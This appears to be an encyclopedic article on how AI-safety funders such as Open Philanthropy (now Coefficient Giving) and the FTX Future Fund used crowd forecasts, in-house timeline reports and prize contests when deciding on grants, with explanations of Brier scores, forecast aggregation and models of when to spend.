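# Crowd forecasts in philanthropic funding decisions about AI risk

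## The funders, the forecasts and how a probability can affect a grant

A crowd forecast combines the judgments of many people into a probability or a date. Those people may answer on a website, trade in a market or sit on a recruited panel. From 2019 to 2026, several foundations that fund AI safety work (research and policy work meant to keep advanced AI from causing disasters) consulted crowd forecasts on two questions. The first was AI timelines, or when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive. AGI here means, roughly, AI that can do nearly all economically valuable work at human cost or less. The second was the chance that advanced AI leads to an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future potential. The foundations also funded some of the platforms and research groups that produced the forecasts, and two of them offered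 prizes to people who could change the foundations' own probabilities. It is harder to establish whether the forecasts changed where the money went, because a foundation usually has several reasons for a grant and seldom publishes how much each one counted.

### The funders

The largest of these funders by far is Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. It began as a partnership between the charity evaluator GiveWell and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, and became independent in June 2017, according to GiveWell (2017). It has funded AI safety since 2015, as one of about a dozen causes. When it announced its new name, Coefficient Giving (2025) put its giving with Tuna and Moskovitz at over $4 billion. More is available. Forbes India's *Change agents* estimates Moskovitz's personal fortune at $11 billion, with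 about $10 billion already in Good Ventures. According to *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), Coefficient Giving committed $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 to technical AI safety, security and the training of new people, and expects to commit over $1 billion in 2026, including $352 million in August alone.

Sam Bankman-Fried and his colleagues at the cryptocurrency exchange FTX paid for the FTX Future Fund, which lasted only from February to November 2022. Its staff resigned when the exchange collapsed, two months after they had offered prizes for changing the fund's probabilities. The fund's grants came to $132 million according to Longterm Wiki's *Coefficient Giving*, a machine-compiled page and so a weak authority. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose main donor is the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, allocated $34.33 million in 2025, about $29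 million of it to AI, according to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025). Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) lists a dozen funders besides Coefficient, among them the donor adviser Longview Philanthropy ($60 million in 2025, perhaps $200 million in 2026) and the OpenAI Foundation (perhaps $250 million in 2026). Many of the figures are guesses from public information, and some money appears in two rows. The 2026 estimates for all twelve add up to about $850 million, less than Coefficient alone expects to commit. The beliefs of a few people at Coefficient about AI timelines therefore matter a good deal to everyone who works in the field.

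### Where a crowd forecast comes from

Metaculus, which opened in 2015, is the forecasting platform that appears most often in funders' writing about AI. Anyone can register and enter a probability for an event, or a spread of probabilities over possible dates. The site's community estimate is a median that gives recent forecasts more weight, so a forecast last updated two years ago counts for little. Members earn points for accuracy once the answer is known, and some tournaments also award cash. Members choose which questions to answer, so the people who forecast on an AGI question are those who found it interesting.

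A prediction market derives a probability from trading rather than from an average of forecasts. Traders buy and sell a contract that pays one dollar if an event happens, until the price settles. A price of 30 cents then corresponds to a probability of about 30%. Traders gain when they disagree with the current price and turn out to be right, and those who stake more have more influence on the price. Polymarket and Kalshi use real money. Manifold, which carries many questions on AI, built its markets around play money.

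A superforecaster is someone chosen for high accuracy in past forecasting tournaments. The firm Good Judgment sells superforecasters' forecasts. It grew out of a research project that competed from 2011 to 2015 in a tournament run by an American intelligence research agency. Each year, the project promoted roughly the most accurate 2% of its volunteers to superforecaster. It got its best results by giving more weight to recent forecasts and to people with better records, then moving the combined probability closer to 0% or 100%, on the reasoning that each person held only part of the evidence. Entry to the panel therefore rewards accuracy, though mostly on questions that resolved within about a year.

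The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), a research group that studies forecasts by experts and superforecasters, also recruits panels of specialists, such as computer scientists, economists and people from AI companies. It usually reports their median answer. FRI chooses these specialists for their knowledge of the subject, not their past accuracy. On long-range questions, a fee can reward them only for taking part and thinking hard.

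In Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), Alexander Berger wrote that over the previous couple of years domain experts had predicted the rate of AI progress more accurately than superforecasters. He added that new models were reaching benchmarks (standard tests of ability) much faster than most people in either group had expected.

### Credences and scores

A funder that reads a crowd forecast still has to settle on its own probability. Philosophers and forecasters call this a credence and explain it through betting odds. Someone with a 10% credence that AGI will arrive by 2030 regards 10 cents as a fair price to buy or sell a ticket that pays $1 if it does, which means odds of 9 to 1 against. Someone who gives 60% to AGI by 2040 and 50% to no AGI by 2040 is inconsistent, because they should be willing to pay $1.10 for two tickets that will together return exactly $1.

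Writing a probability as a number makes it clearer to other people. Coefficient Giving points out on its Forecasting Fund page that "probably" may mean 60% to one colleague and 90% to another. People can also check a number afterwards, usually with the Brier score, which is the square of the difference between the forecast and the outcome. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, and lower scores are better. A forecaster who gave 80% to an event that happened scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04. If the event had not happened, the score would have been (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64. A forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25 on every question.

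Because the error is squared, forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. Someone who believes 80%, and says so, can expect a score of 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16. If they claim certainty to look bold, their expected score worsens to 0.20.

The probabilities that matter most to an AI safety funder, though, are scored too late to help or never. If humanity dies out, nobody will be left to score the forecasts. If it survives the century, a forecaster who gave extinction a 1% chance scores 0.0001 and one who gave it 10% scores 0.01, which puts the 1% forecaster ahead. That ranking is very weak evidence of who forecast better, because humanity would also survive nine times in ten if the risk really were 10%. Scorers need many comparable questions to tell a good forecaster from a lucky one, and extinction is only one question. A forecast that AGI will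 arrive by 2050 can eventually be scored, but a foundation that relied on it in 2026 will have spent the money long before then.

Prediction markets have the same problem. Nobody would be alive to collect on a ticket that pays out if humanity goes extinct. A ticket on an event in 2050 locks up money for 24 years, and at 4% interest a dollar received then is worth 39 cents today. Even two traders certain of opposite outcomes would together pay only 78 cents for a pair of tickets that costs a dollar. Unless the operator pays interest on stakes, nobody gains by holding such a ticket to the end, and any trading is largely a bet on what other traders will think next year.

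Funders can instead look at how the same people did on questions that resolved sooner. Berger did this informally in his letter, where he was struck by how much more accurate people with short AGI timelines had been than he had. Such a track record is reasonable evidence about who understands the pace of AI progress, but much weaker evidence about extinction, which also depends on how AI systems behave once they are powerful and how governments and companies respond. Forecasts about single grants are easier to check. Coefficient's grantmakers often predict the outcomes of the grants they recommend, and many of those predictions resolve soon enough for them to learn from the results.

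### Ways of combining forecasts

Suppose three people put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 1%, 10% and 50%. Their mean is about 20% and their median is 10%. Many forecasting researchers prefer the geometric mean of odds. The three forecasts correspond to odds of 1/99, 1/9 and 1. Their product is about 0.00112, and the cube root of that is about 0.104. Odds of 0.104 convert to a probability of 0.104 / 1.104, or about 9%.

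So the same three opinions can yield a headline figure of 20% or 9%. The methods also respond differently when one person changes their mind:

| Forecasts | Mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1%, 10%, 50% | 20% | 10% | 9% |
| 0.1%, 10%, 50% | 20% | 10% | 5% |
| 1%, 10%, 90% | 34% | 10% | 18% |

The mean hardly changes if a forecaster answers 0.1% instead of 1%, although the two answers differ by a factor of ten. The median stays the same when an extreme forecast becomes more extreme, which limits the influence of cranks but also of outliers who happen to know something. The geometric mean of odds responds to such changes, but a single answer of 0% makes the result zero.

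The right method depends on why the three people are thought to disagree. If exactly one of them has the correct view and nobody can tell which, a funder who wants the expected risk should take the mean. If all three are interpreting much the same evidence with some random error, the median or the geometric mean of odds will often be a better estimate. Both descriptions are partly true of AI risk, and individual answers can range from well under 1% to above 50%, so the choice of method can change the result as much as a good deal of new evidence would.

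### Three decisions that a probability can affect

The broadest decision is how much to give to AI risk rather than to malaria, farm animals or pandemics. Coefficient Giving compares causes by importance, neglectedness (how little money others give) and tractability (how far money can help), and the probability of catastrophe directly affects importance. A programme that removed one-hundredth of AI risk would lower the probability of catastrophe by 0.2 percentage points if the risk were 20%, but by 0.09 percentage points if it were 9%, less than half as much for the same money. The 20% and 9% figures differ only because they use different averages. In practice, the probability affects grants less directly, because Coefficient Giving considers formal cost-effectiveness analysis of single grants less informative when the goal is to reduce the chance of catastrophe, and relies more on intermediate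 goals, qualitative comparison and ranking.

A modest probability was enough for the early grants. In *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025*, Berger (2025) quotes his co-founder Holden Karnofsky's 2016 estimate of at least a 10% chance, within 20 years, of transformative AI, meaning AI with effects on the scale of the industrial revolution. A forecast can change a decision only if another plausible value would have led to a different decision, and for an organisation that already thought the cause neglected, 10% and 30% might have led to the same early grants.

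A larger AI budget does not by itself show that anyone's credence rose. Reid (2026), in *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028*, announced that Coefficient and Good Ventures would give $4.5 billion to GiveWell's global health recommendations from 2026 through 2028, including $1 billion in 2026. Funding for global health and AI safety grew together because there was more money to give.

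Timelines affect the choice among AI projects more directly. Training programmes take years to produce results. In 2019 Coefficient Giving made a first grant of $250,000 to a student side project that became MATS, a mentoring programme. Its first cohort had five fellows, and it now runs several cohorts a year of around 100 people each. A funder who expected AGI in 2021 would have had little reason to make that grant. Someone who expects AGI in 2028 will lean towards projects that can deliver within months. In 2025 Coefficient set up a team under Claire Zabel to work out what to do if transformative AI arrives within a few years. Its other AI teams hedge across different timelines, and the head of its AI and biosecurity grantmaking wrote in September 2026 that most of the work is worth doing even if timelines are long. A changed forecast may have little effect on who receives grants for that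 part of the portfolio.

The forecast date of AGI affects how fast a foundation should spend more than it affects any other decision. Suppose, for simplicity, that money helps only if the foundation spends it before AGI arrives, and that its investments return 7% a year. Waiting a year turns $100 into $107, but if the yearly chance of AGI is *h*, the foundation loses the use of that $107 with probability *h*. Waiting is better if 107 × (1 − *h*) exceeds 100, so *h* must be below about 6.5%. If the chance is the same every year, that corresponds to a median arrival about ten years away. Moving the median from 20 years to five raises the yearly chance from about 3% to 13%, which makes spending now better than waiting.

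Real foundations must consider factors that this calculation leaves out. In March 2025 Berger said that whether to advise Good Ventures to spend significantly faster, as timelines seemed to shorten, was a central and open question, and he named the supply of good opportunities as a major input. Grantmakers' time is also limited. According to *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruiting post for Coefficient's AI teams, making one fewer hire usually leaves millions of dollars unspent for longer. Expected donations from other people are another reason to spend sooner. Transformer, whose main funder is Coefficient, calculates in *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* that the seven co-founders of the AI company Anthropic, who have pledged 80% of their wealth, could give about $37.8 billion in total at the valuation of February 2026. The article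 reports an argument by Jeff Kaufman, a director at the biosecurity group SecureBio, that a dollar given now is worth more if so much money will reach the same charities next year. Reid gives much the same reason for speeding up grants in global health, where AGI timelines play no obvious part.

These motives are hard to separate even when a funder lists them. In March 2026 Berger wrote that Coefficient's AI giving might not increase dramatically that year. By September the organisation expected to roughly triple it. It gave three reasons: many experts now expected transformative AI sooner, the programme head's own timelines had shortened, and a wave of new donors might be coming. The announcement attributes the programme head's change of mind to rapid progress in capabilities, AI agents that write software, the revenue of AI companies and daily use of the tools, but it does not name any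 crowd forecast.

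## 2019 to 2022: forecasts in funders' reasoning before the prizes

In 2019 Open Philanthropy had little evidence that anyone could forecast decades ahead. Luke Muehlhauser, a member of its staff, reviewed past forecasts looking ten or more years ahead and reported in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019) that he could learn little from them, partly because they were often worded too loosely to judge. Over the next three years the organisation drew its published probabilities for AI mainly from its own researchers' reports. It also paid outside forecasters to predict AI progress over months and years, and its grantmakers kept predicting the results of their grants.

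### The in-house reports

Ajeya Cotra, a senior researcher at Open Philanthropy, wrote the best known of these reports, on when transformative AI would arrive. She defined transformative AI as software that would raise the world economy's growth rate from 2–3% a year to 20–30%. When she posted her *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020), she asked readers not to share its main charts on social media, because the conclusions did not yet reflect Open Philanthropy's "institutional view".

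Cotra's method is called biological anchors. She estimated how much computation it would take to train an AI model as big as a human brain to do the hardest things people do, and then when that much computation would be cheap enough for somebody to buy. Suppose, to use invented figures, that the training would cost $1 trillion at today's prices, nobody will pay more than $1 billion, and the price of computation halves every two and a half years. The price has to fall a thousandfold, which takes ten halvings, or 25 years. If the training needs a thousand times more computation, it takes another 25 years.

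Uncertainty about how much computation transformative AI would need becomes decades of uncertainty about when it will arrive. According to Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors*, Cotra spread 90% of her probability over several estimates of the computation needed and kept 10% for the possibility that all of them were far too low. In the blogger Scott Alexander's summary, Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, she ended up with a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

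Her colleague Tom Davidson forecast transformative AI using only how long people had been trying to build it, how many researchers and how much computation they had put into it, and the fact that they had not yet succeeded. The simplest calculation of this kind is Laplace's rule of succession. After *n* years without success, it gives a chance of *m* / (*n* + *m* + 1) that success will come within the next *m* years. AI research began in 1956, so in 2021 the rule gave 15 / 81, or about 19%, for success by 2036. Davidson's calculation was more elaborate, and his central estimates were lower: 8% by 2036, 13% by 2060 and 20% by 2100.

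Joe Carlsmith, also at Open Philanthropy, dealt with the danger instead of the date. In a 2021 report he split the path to an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 into six steps, and gave each a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones had happened:

| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| People can build sufficiently capable AI systems, and can afford to | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to do so | 80% |
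| Safe systems are much harder to build than attractive unsafe ones | 40% |
| Some unsafe systems seek power and do enormous damage | 65% |
| The problem grows until humanity permanently loses power | 40% |
| That loss amounts to an existential catastrophe | 95% |

The product is about 5%, but raising the two 40% figures to 60% would bring it to about 12%. Carlsmith later raised his estimate to more than 10%.

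Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, brought the timelines reports together in a 2021 series of blog posts called "The Most Important Century". In *AI Timelines*, he wrote that his colleagues had produced many of the reports to inform their grantmaking for the long-term future. His estimates appear below beside three of his sources. Strictly speaking, the survey figures refer to human-level machine intelligence.

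| Source | By 2036 | By 2060 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey of AI researchers | about 20% | about 50% | about 70% |
| Cotra's biological anchors | over 10% | about 50% by 2055 | about 80% |
| Davidson's calculation | 8% | 13% | 20% |
| Karnofsky's own estimate | over 10% | about 50% | about two-thirds |

An average of the three sources would be a little under 40% by 2060, so Karnofsky evidently gave Davidson's figures less weight. He used them mainly to answer people who thought the idea needed extraordinary proof. He argued that if even a calculation that ignored recent progress gave 8% by 2036, nobody should be too surprised by an early arrival. He used the economic reports similarly. One extrapolated the world economy's past growth and put an explosion in growth between 2043 and 2065. Another found no good economic reason to dismiss transformative AI this century.

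Karnofsky was also modest about what Cotra's method could do. In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* (2021), he wrote that he found it useful even though he agreed with most of the criticisms he had heard. A rough bound may be enough to decide whether to work on AI at all, though not to choose among projects.

### What surveys and Metaculus contributed

The survey of AI researchers was the only crowd forecast in Karnofsky's table, which has no figure from Metaculus or any other forecasting platform. He had limited confidence in the survey. A minority of the researchers had answered a slightly different question and given much later dates, and he saw signs that the respondents had not thought very hard. He also doubted that building AI qualified people to forecast it. He wrote that relying on AI researchers alone would be like asking solar energy or oil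 companies to forecast climate change, because they would have only part of the picture.

Karnofsky did not think a better group of experts existed. He wrote that his claims concerned topics that "simply have no 'field' of experts devoted to studying them". The relevant questions spanned AI, neuroscience, economics, history and probability. He thought the work resembled modelling an election or trading in financial markets more than academic research. He saw no large, robust institution devoted to the question, though his comparison might seem to favour Metaculus, whose members forecast elections.

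He had some sympathy for readers who would rather wait until hundreds of experts had criticised each other's work and reached agreement, as climate scientists had. He agreed that the discussion was small, homogeneous and insular. But he argued that a field of experts like that might take decades to form, and he compared waiting for it to ignoring the early evidence about COVID-19. He also thought that publishing and promoting the argument was the best way to attract anyone who could refute it. Finally, he argued that people who reject every idea without expert consensus will never be among the first to act on an important one.

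These are reasons to act under uncertainty, and they do little to support a particular date. Karnofsky also says that he and some colleagues suspected this could be the most important century before they wrote the reports, and that they wrote them partly to give critics something precise enough to attack. Open Philanthropy then commissioned reviews from outside specialists, including machine learning researchers for Cotra's report and economists for the one on explosive growth. Some reviewers disagreed significantly, but Karnofsky ended up believing the hypothesis more strongly.

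Metaculus did enter the public argument as corroboration. In his review, Alexander counted it in Cotra's favour that her date was close to those of Metaculus forecasters and the surveyed researchers. He then raised the possibility that people who predict advanced AI tend to put it about thirty years away, whatever year they are writing in. Cotra's median was 32 years away. If everyone shares that habit, their agreement adds little evidence. Metaculus forecasters could also read the survey and Cotra's report before forecasting, so the three were not fully independent. Karnofsky began with biological anchors when he sent the economist Tyler Cowen a very short version of his case, which appeared on Marginal Revolution as *Holden Karnofsky emails me on transformative AI* (2022).

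### Whether the in-house dates steered grants

Alexander expected Cotra's report to affect millions of dollars in funding. People who followed Open Philanthropy closely still disagree about whether it did. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and a long-standing critic of biological anchors, claimed in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* (December 2025) that mistaken beliefs about timelines and the risk of ruin had been "in control of funding", and he invited people to correct him. His main example was Cotra's median, which was some thirty years away.

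Several people who had dealt with Open Philanthropy's staff disagreed. One replied to Yudkowsky that many staff members expected AI in under thirty years and put the risk above 10%, and that many thought they could do more good in scenarios where AI came early and was hard to control. This person had the impression that most of the AI safety money went towards those scenarios. Another participant thought Carlsmith's low estimate had been silly at the time, and that most people working on AI risk grants had higher estimates.

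A funder can reasonably behave this way without changing its median forecast. Suppose it gives AI a 10% chance of arriving early. To be the better choice, a grant that helps only if AI arrives early must then do more than nine times as much good in that scenario as a grant that helps only if AI arrives late would do in the other. If the chance is 30%, it must do only about 2.3 times as much. So the probability of early arrival, and how much a grant could achieve in that case, may matter more than the median year.

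The replies are recollections, written years later by people with some stake in the answer, and they do not trace particular grants. They do include a checkable history of one later report, on how fast AI might improve once it could do much of its own research. Davidson had the basic model in a spreadsheet by December 2021 and spent about a year adding features and collecting comments. Open Philanthropy published the report two months after the release of ChatGPT. Grantmakers who talked to Davidson could have acted on his ideas long before outsiders read them. Yudkowsky was not persuaded. He thought that funders who half-believed in the danger would pay for papers on it just in case, and that such papers tended to do net harm.

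### Paying crowds to forecast AI progress

Open Philanthropy did pay for crowd forecasts in these years, though on much narrower questions. In 2019 it commissioned forecasts on AI progress from Metaculus, and the forecasting company Hypermind ran the same questions in parallel. The questions covered computing hardware, benchmark scores, the number of research papers and economic measures such as the value of technology companies. Some would resolve within six months and others after more than six years.

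Open Philanthropy paid Hypermind $121,124 under a contract that Muehlhauser investigated. Good Ventures' *Hypermind — AI Forecasting Tournament* dates the contract to March 2021, which fits the contest dates of 16 February to 9 April 2021 in ActuIA's *Hypermind launches major forecasting competition on AI progress to 2023*. Open Philanthropy also gave Metaculus $100,000 for the tournament, separately from its later, much larger general grants. The two payments total about $2,000 for each of the 111 questions.

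In *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, Javier Prieto of Open Philanthropy (2023) checked the Metaculus forecasts on the 69 questions that had clear answers by June 2023. Prieto looked at where each true value fell within the range of possibilities the crowd had considered. If the forecasts were unbiased, a tenth of the true values should fall in each tenth of that range. The forecasts showed no overall bias, but the crowd had underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated growth in computing power and research papers.

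One question was how well AI systems would find objects in photographs by 14 January 2022, on a test called COCO. The crowd's median forecast was 58.9, and the best result was 63.3. The crowd had given only about a 7% chance to a score at least that high. Progress on the test had not jumped, so the forecasters had apparently underestimated a fairly steady trend.

The crowd was not very accurate either. Prieto used a score on which zero means doing no better than treating every value in the permitted range as equally likely. The tournament forecasts averaged 0.70, and about 30% of them scored below zero. The average for all resolved Metaculus questions of the same type was 2.17. Questions with more forecasters did not get better scores, though every question had at least 25. An earlier set of questions, which Metaculus had put to a mix of its best forecasters and AI safety experts, averaged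 1.77, but there were only 11 of them and they may have been easier.

Prieto saw problems with concluding that AI systems improve quickly on tests while their effect on the world lags behind. Some of the hardware questions concerned supercomputers that mostly run scientific simulations, and the number of new papers over six months depends heavily on conference deadlines. Most of the questions also came due before ChatGPT and GPT-4 appeared or very soon after. He wrote that the conclusions were his own and not Open Philanthropy's, and he did not link any of the forecasts to a grant.

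### Steinhardt's benchmark contest

Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher at Berkeley and a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy, organised a second contest on Hypermind in August 2021. Forecasters predicted the best score any AI system would achieve on each of four benchmarks by 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025. Each benchmark had a prize pool of $5,000 spread over the four years. With 60 to 70 participants, this averaged about $20 per person for each answer.

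Open Philanthropy also paid for this contest, as Steinhardt has confirmed. He thought the payment had gone straight to Hypermind, which would explain why it does not appear under his name. This payment may be the second contract listed in Open Philanthropy's *Hypermind — AI Forecasting*, from March 2021 and worth $147,180. The contract's stated purpose is only to support forecasts on AI development.

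The first results were a surprise:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Crowd forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | Competition mathematics | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | Exam questions in many subjects | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Something Something v2 | Recognising actions in video | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10 | Recognising images altered to fool the system | 70.4% | 66.6% |

By 2022, AI systems had scored roughly as well on MATH as the crowd had expected for 2025. The results for both MATH and MMLU fell outside the ranges that forecasters had given a 90% chance. If the four questions were independent and the ranges were sound, two or more misses would happen about 5% of the time. But the questions were not really independent, because better language models raise scores on both MATH and MMLU. The MATH record also came out on the day the question closed, and the crowd would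 have looked much better if it had come out a day later. Progress was disappointing only on the test of resistance to deliberate deception, which is arguably the closest to safety.

Steinhardt considered whether he had hired poor forecasters or paid them too little. Hypermind's software had also prevented them from entering very wide ranges on some questions. Eli Lifland, who took part, thought this might explain the miss on MMLU but almost certainly not the one on MATH. According to his *Personal forecasting retrospective*, Lifland missed two questions badly and still finished slightly above average, 70th out of 146. Steinhardt had separately paid about $2,500 to Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a strong record and an interest in AI, who could enter any range they liked. They had forecast the MATH score for 2026, and the 2022 result was already higher than about three-quarters of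 the outcomes they considered likely.

The forecasts were poor, but they had moved Steinhardt in the right direction. In 2021 the best system solved 6.9% of the MATH problems, and the crowd expected 52% by 2025. Steinhardt found this forecast startling, called it a big update, and said he now expected faster progress over the next four years. He guessed that most machine learning researchers would have predicted even less progress than he had. This is one of the clearer cases from the period of a crowd forecast changing the mind of someone close to a funder, though he did not say that it changed any advice he gave about grants.

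After the miss, Steinhardt registered his own forecasts for 2023. The best scores that year were 69.6% on MATH and 86.4% on MMLU. In *AI forecasting two years in*, Steinhardt (2023) judged that he and the Metaculus crowd had both done well, with Metaculus slightly ahead. Hypermind came last, and its MMLU forecast was far too low for the second year running. In another tournament, AI experts seemed to have done better than superforecasters, though the questions were about 2024 and he could judge the forecasts only indirectly. He became somewhat more optimistic that experts could forecast well if they had some training and a reason to take care.

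Two benchmarks in one year are a small sample for ranking anyone. Some people also had information the crowd lacked. One participant in the Hypermind contest said he avoided the MMLU question because he had known GPT-4's score for months before the public did. Crowd forecasts since then have not always been too low. In Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, the median forecast for FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, was 40% and the result was 40.7%. On SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, forecasters expected 88% and the best system reached 80.9%. Their cybersecurity forecast was again much too low, at 62% when the result was 82%.

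Even with a perfect forecast that an AI system would solve half of a set of competition problems in 2025, Open Philanthropy would still have had to judge when AI would transform the economy. A higher benchmark score than expected is a reason to expect transformative AI sooner, but estimating how much sooner requires a model like Cotra's or the grantmaker's own sense of the field.

### Predictions about individual grants

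Grantmakers at Open Philanthropy had more practice at predicting the results of their own grants. The predictions went into a table in the grant write-up. *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?* (Prieto, 2022) gives a typical example, a 70% chance that the recipient would reach a certain milestone within a year. The slides for *How accurate are Open Phil's predictions?* (Prieto, 2022) include an example of an 80% prediction that a research institute would hire at least two postdoctoral researchers by July 2022.

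By then Open Philanthropy's staff had made 2,850 predictions, of which 743 had come due and been scored as true or false. Their Brier score was 0.217, somewhat better than the 0.250 from answering 50% every time. A person who said 68% every time, and was right 68% of the time, would have scored almost exactly the same.

That does not mean they were poor judges, because some outcomes are hard to predict, and a forecaster who honestly says 60% cannot get a very good Brier score. Calibration is a separate measure of whether things that people call 70% likely happen about 70% of the time. The staff were reasonably well calibrated except in predictions of 90% or more, where they were overconfident, though only eight of those had a score. Among their lowest predictions, which averaged 6%, 12% of the events happened. When a reader asked about overconfidence overall, Prieto pooled the predictions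 into two groups and found weak evidence of it.

About three-quarters of the predictions had no score yet, and those with early deadlines may differ from the rest. The staff also recorded the outcomes themselves, so they could have interpreted vague predictions generously. More fundamentally, most such predictions are about what a recipient will do, so a grantmaker can correctly predict two new hires without knowing whether those people will make AI any safer.

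Prieto's team sent grantmakers statistics on the accuracy of their predictions, hoping they would be useful. When asked how much the predictions affected decisions, Prieto deferred to the grantmakers and guessed that predictions were one piece of evidence among others. The study did not include a comparison with grants that staff made without predictions, so it cannot show whether the practice led to better choices.

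### Spending now or later

At a 5% return, a dollar held for a year is worth 1.05 × (1 − *h*), where *h* is the yearly chance that AGI makes it useless. The dollar is worth $1.029 if *h* is 2% (a median AGI arrival about 34 years away) and $0.945 if *h* is 10% (a median less than seven years away). Cotra's median was 32 years away when she published it, so on her timelines waiting is better by this simple calculation.

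In *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (2022), Tristan Cook and Guillaume Corlouer built a fuller model and reached a different conclusion. They tentatively recommended that funders together spend at least 5% of their capital on AI risk each year, and in some cases up to 35%. They put actual spending at no more than 3%. In most cases, they found the best schedule 5% to 15% better than spending only the interest.

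Cook and Corlouer model a funder that wants to maximise the chance that humanity builds safe AI. It spends money to build up a stock of research and influence over AI developers, with each extra dollar achieving less than the one before, while its unspent capital grows. The funder may also learn AGI's arrival date from a "fire alarm" shortly beforehand and try to spend everything it has left. Holding money back does less harm if there is an alarm, but diminishing returns limit how much last-minute spending can achieve.

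Very slow spending does badly in such a model because any money left over when AGI arrives without warning has achieved nothing. If a funder starts with $100 million, earns 5% a year and gives away a fixed share at the start of each year, after ten years it will have about $120 million left with a 3% share, $98 million with a 5% share and $2 million with a 35% share. But the funder that gives away 35% a year will have little left for good projects that come along late.

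AI timelines are an assumption in this model, so its advice depends on whose forecasts a funder uses. Cook (2022), in *How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule*, tried to estimate the value of more accurate timelines. In one example, a funder who was nearly certain of medium timelines became nearly certain of short ones and changed its spending to match, which improved its results by 40% on the model's measure of value. A change of mind in the other direction improved them by 20%. Cook used his own best guesses for the model's parameters. Both examples also involve a near-complete reversal of belief, which a new Metaculus median or survey would seldom justify. The gain from a smaller change could be much smaller.

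Readers on the Effective Altruism Forum questioned the assumptions of the model in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*. One thought 2% a year was far too much to allow for catastrophes other than AI. The reader was also surprised that spending peaked after the most likely date of AGI, and wondered whether this was a reason to reject the model. This can happen if the funder's capacity is still growing and AGI may well come later than its most likely date, but anyone who takes that date seriously would be uncomfortable with the advice.

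Modellers also disagree about what money is worth once AGI exists. The illustration above assumes it is worthless, whereas *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?* assumes that donors get some value from money they still have after AGI arrives, which makes waiting less dangerous. To keep the calculation manageable, that model allows donors to change their spending only once a decade, so it is little use for choosing between spending this year and next.

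Open Philanthropy had another reason not to apply one formula to all its money. It planned to divide its capital into buckets, each following a different view of how to do the most good and each with its own standard for whether to give now or later. A forecast that AGI would arrive sooner might then speed up grants meant to protect the long-term future without changing global health grants.

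## September to November 2022: the Future Fund's prizes for changing its probabilities

Open Philanthropy had asked a few chosen specialists to review its reports on AI. On 23 September 2022, the FTX Future Fund invited the public to challenge its beliefs. In *Announcing the Future Fund's AI Worldview Prize*, Nick Beckstead, Leopold Aschenbrenner and colleagues (2022) published three probabilities and offered prizes of up to $1.5 million, depending on how far people moved them. They thought it quite possible that their concern with AI was "a misguided sideshow", that AI deserved even more of their attention, or that they were working on the wrong parts of the problem. Learning that any of these was true would change how they gave away hundreds of millions of dollars. They had also heard that experts could easily explain the errors in such speculation but could not be bothered to, and a large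 prize would test that.

### The rules

The largest prizes depended on moving a credence to a prize threshold:

| Proposition | Stated credence | Thresholds for $500,000 | Thresholds for $1.5 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| If AGI arrives by 2070, humanity will lose control of it and so go extinct or drastically curtail its future potential | 15% | 7% or 35% | below 3% or above 75% |
| AGI will arrive by 1 January 2043 | 20% | 10% or 45% | below 3% or above 75% |
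| AGI will arrive by 1 January 2100 | 60% | 30% | none |

The fund could also pay intermediate sums for intermediate changes in its probabilities. Even if no credence crossed a threshold, people who agreed with the fund could win $200,000 for writing the new standard reference on one of the questions, and critics could win the same for the standard critique. Beckstead and colleagues said Cotra's report and Karnofsky's "Most Important Century" series would have qualified as references. The three most informative entries would get $50,000 each and the next three to ten would get $15,000 each. These came to at least six prizes worth at least $195,000 in total, though the fund might award fewer if somebody claimed a larger prize.

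Entrants had three months, until 23 December. The fund kept the right to change the rules until 7 October, did not promise to read every entry, and allowed no appeals. It would not award prizes to work it thought dangerous to publish, such as a concrete proposal for building AGI. One reader, Grant Fleming, thought this rule made it harder for people who expect AGI to take a long time to argue their case, because their best argument may be that current AI designs lack some critical component, which is hard to show without naming the component.

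The fund defined AGI by asking entrants to imagine a world where, for any job a person can do, some computer program can do it for $25 an hour or less. AGI would have arrived once AI systems changed the real world as profoundly as they would change that imaginary one, even if a few jobs still needed people. An AI system that caused human extinction would also qualify, whatever happened to the economy. When a reader asked about a person who used AI to engineer a deadly virus, Beckstead said he would not count that, but he probably would count an AI system that planned the attack, made the virus and released it without human direction.

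The word "potential" in the first proposition also had a broad meaning. Eli Lifland asked whether the proposition covered a future that would look great by today's standards but would be worth 1% or less of what humanity could have achieved. Beckstead said it did, so the 15% included some futures that most people alive today would welcome.

### How Beckstead reached his numbers

All three credences were Beckstead's own, and he noted that his colleagues and the fund's donors might not share them. He described them as fair betting odds. Nobody could collect on a bet about extinction, so he agreed with a reader that one has to imagine something like an observer outside the world who settles the bet.

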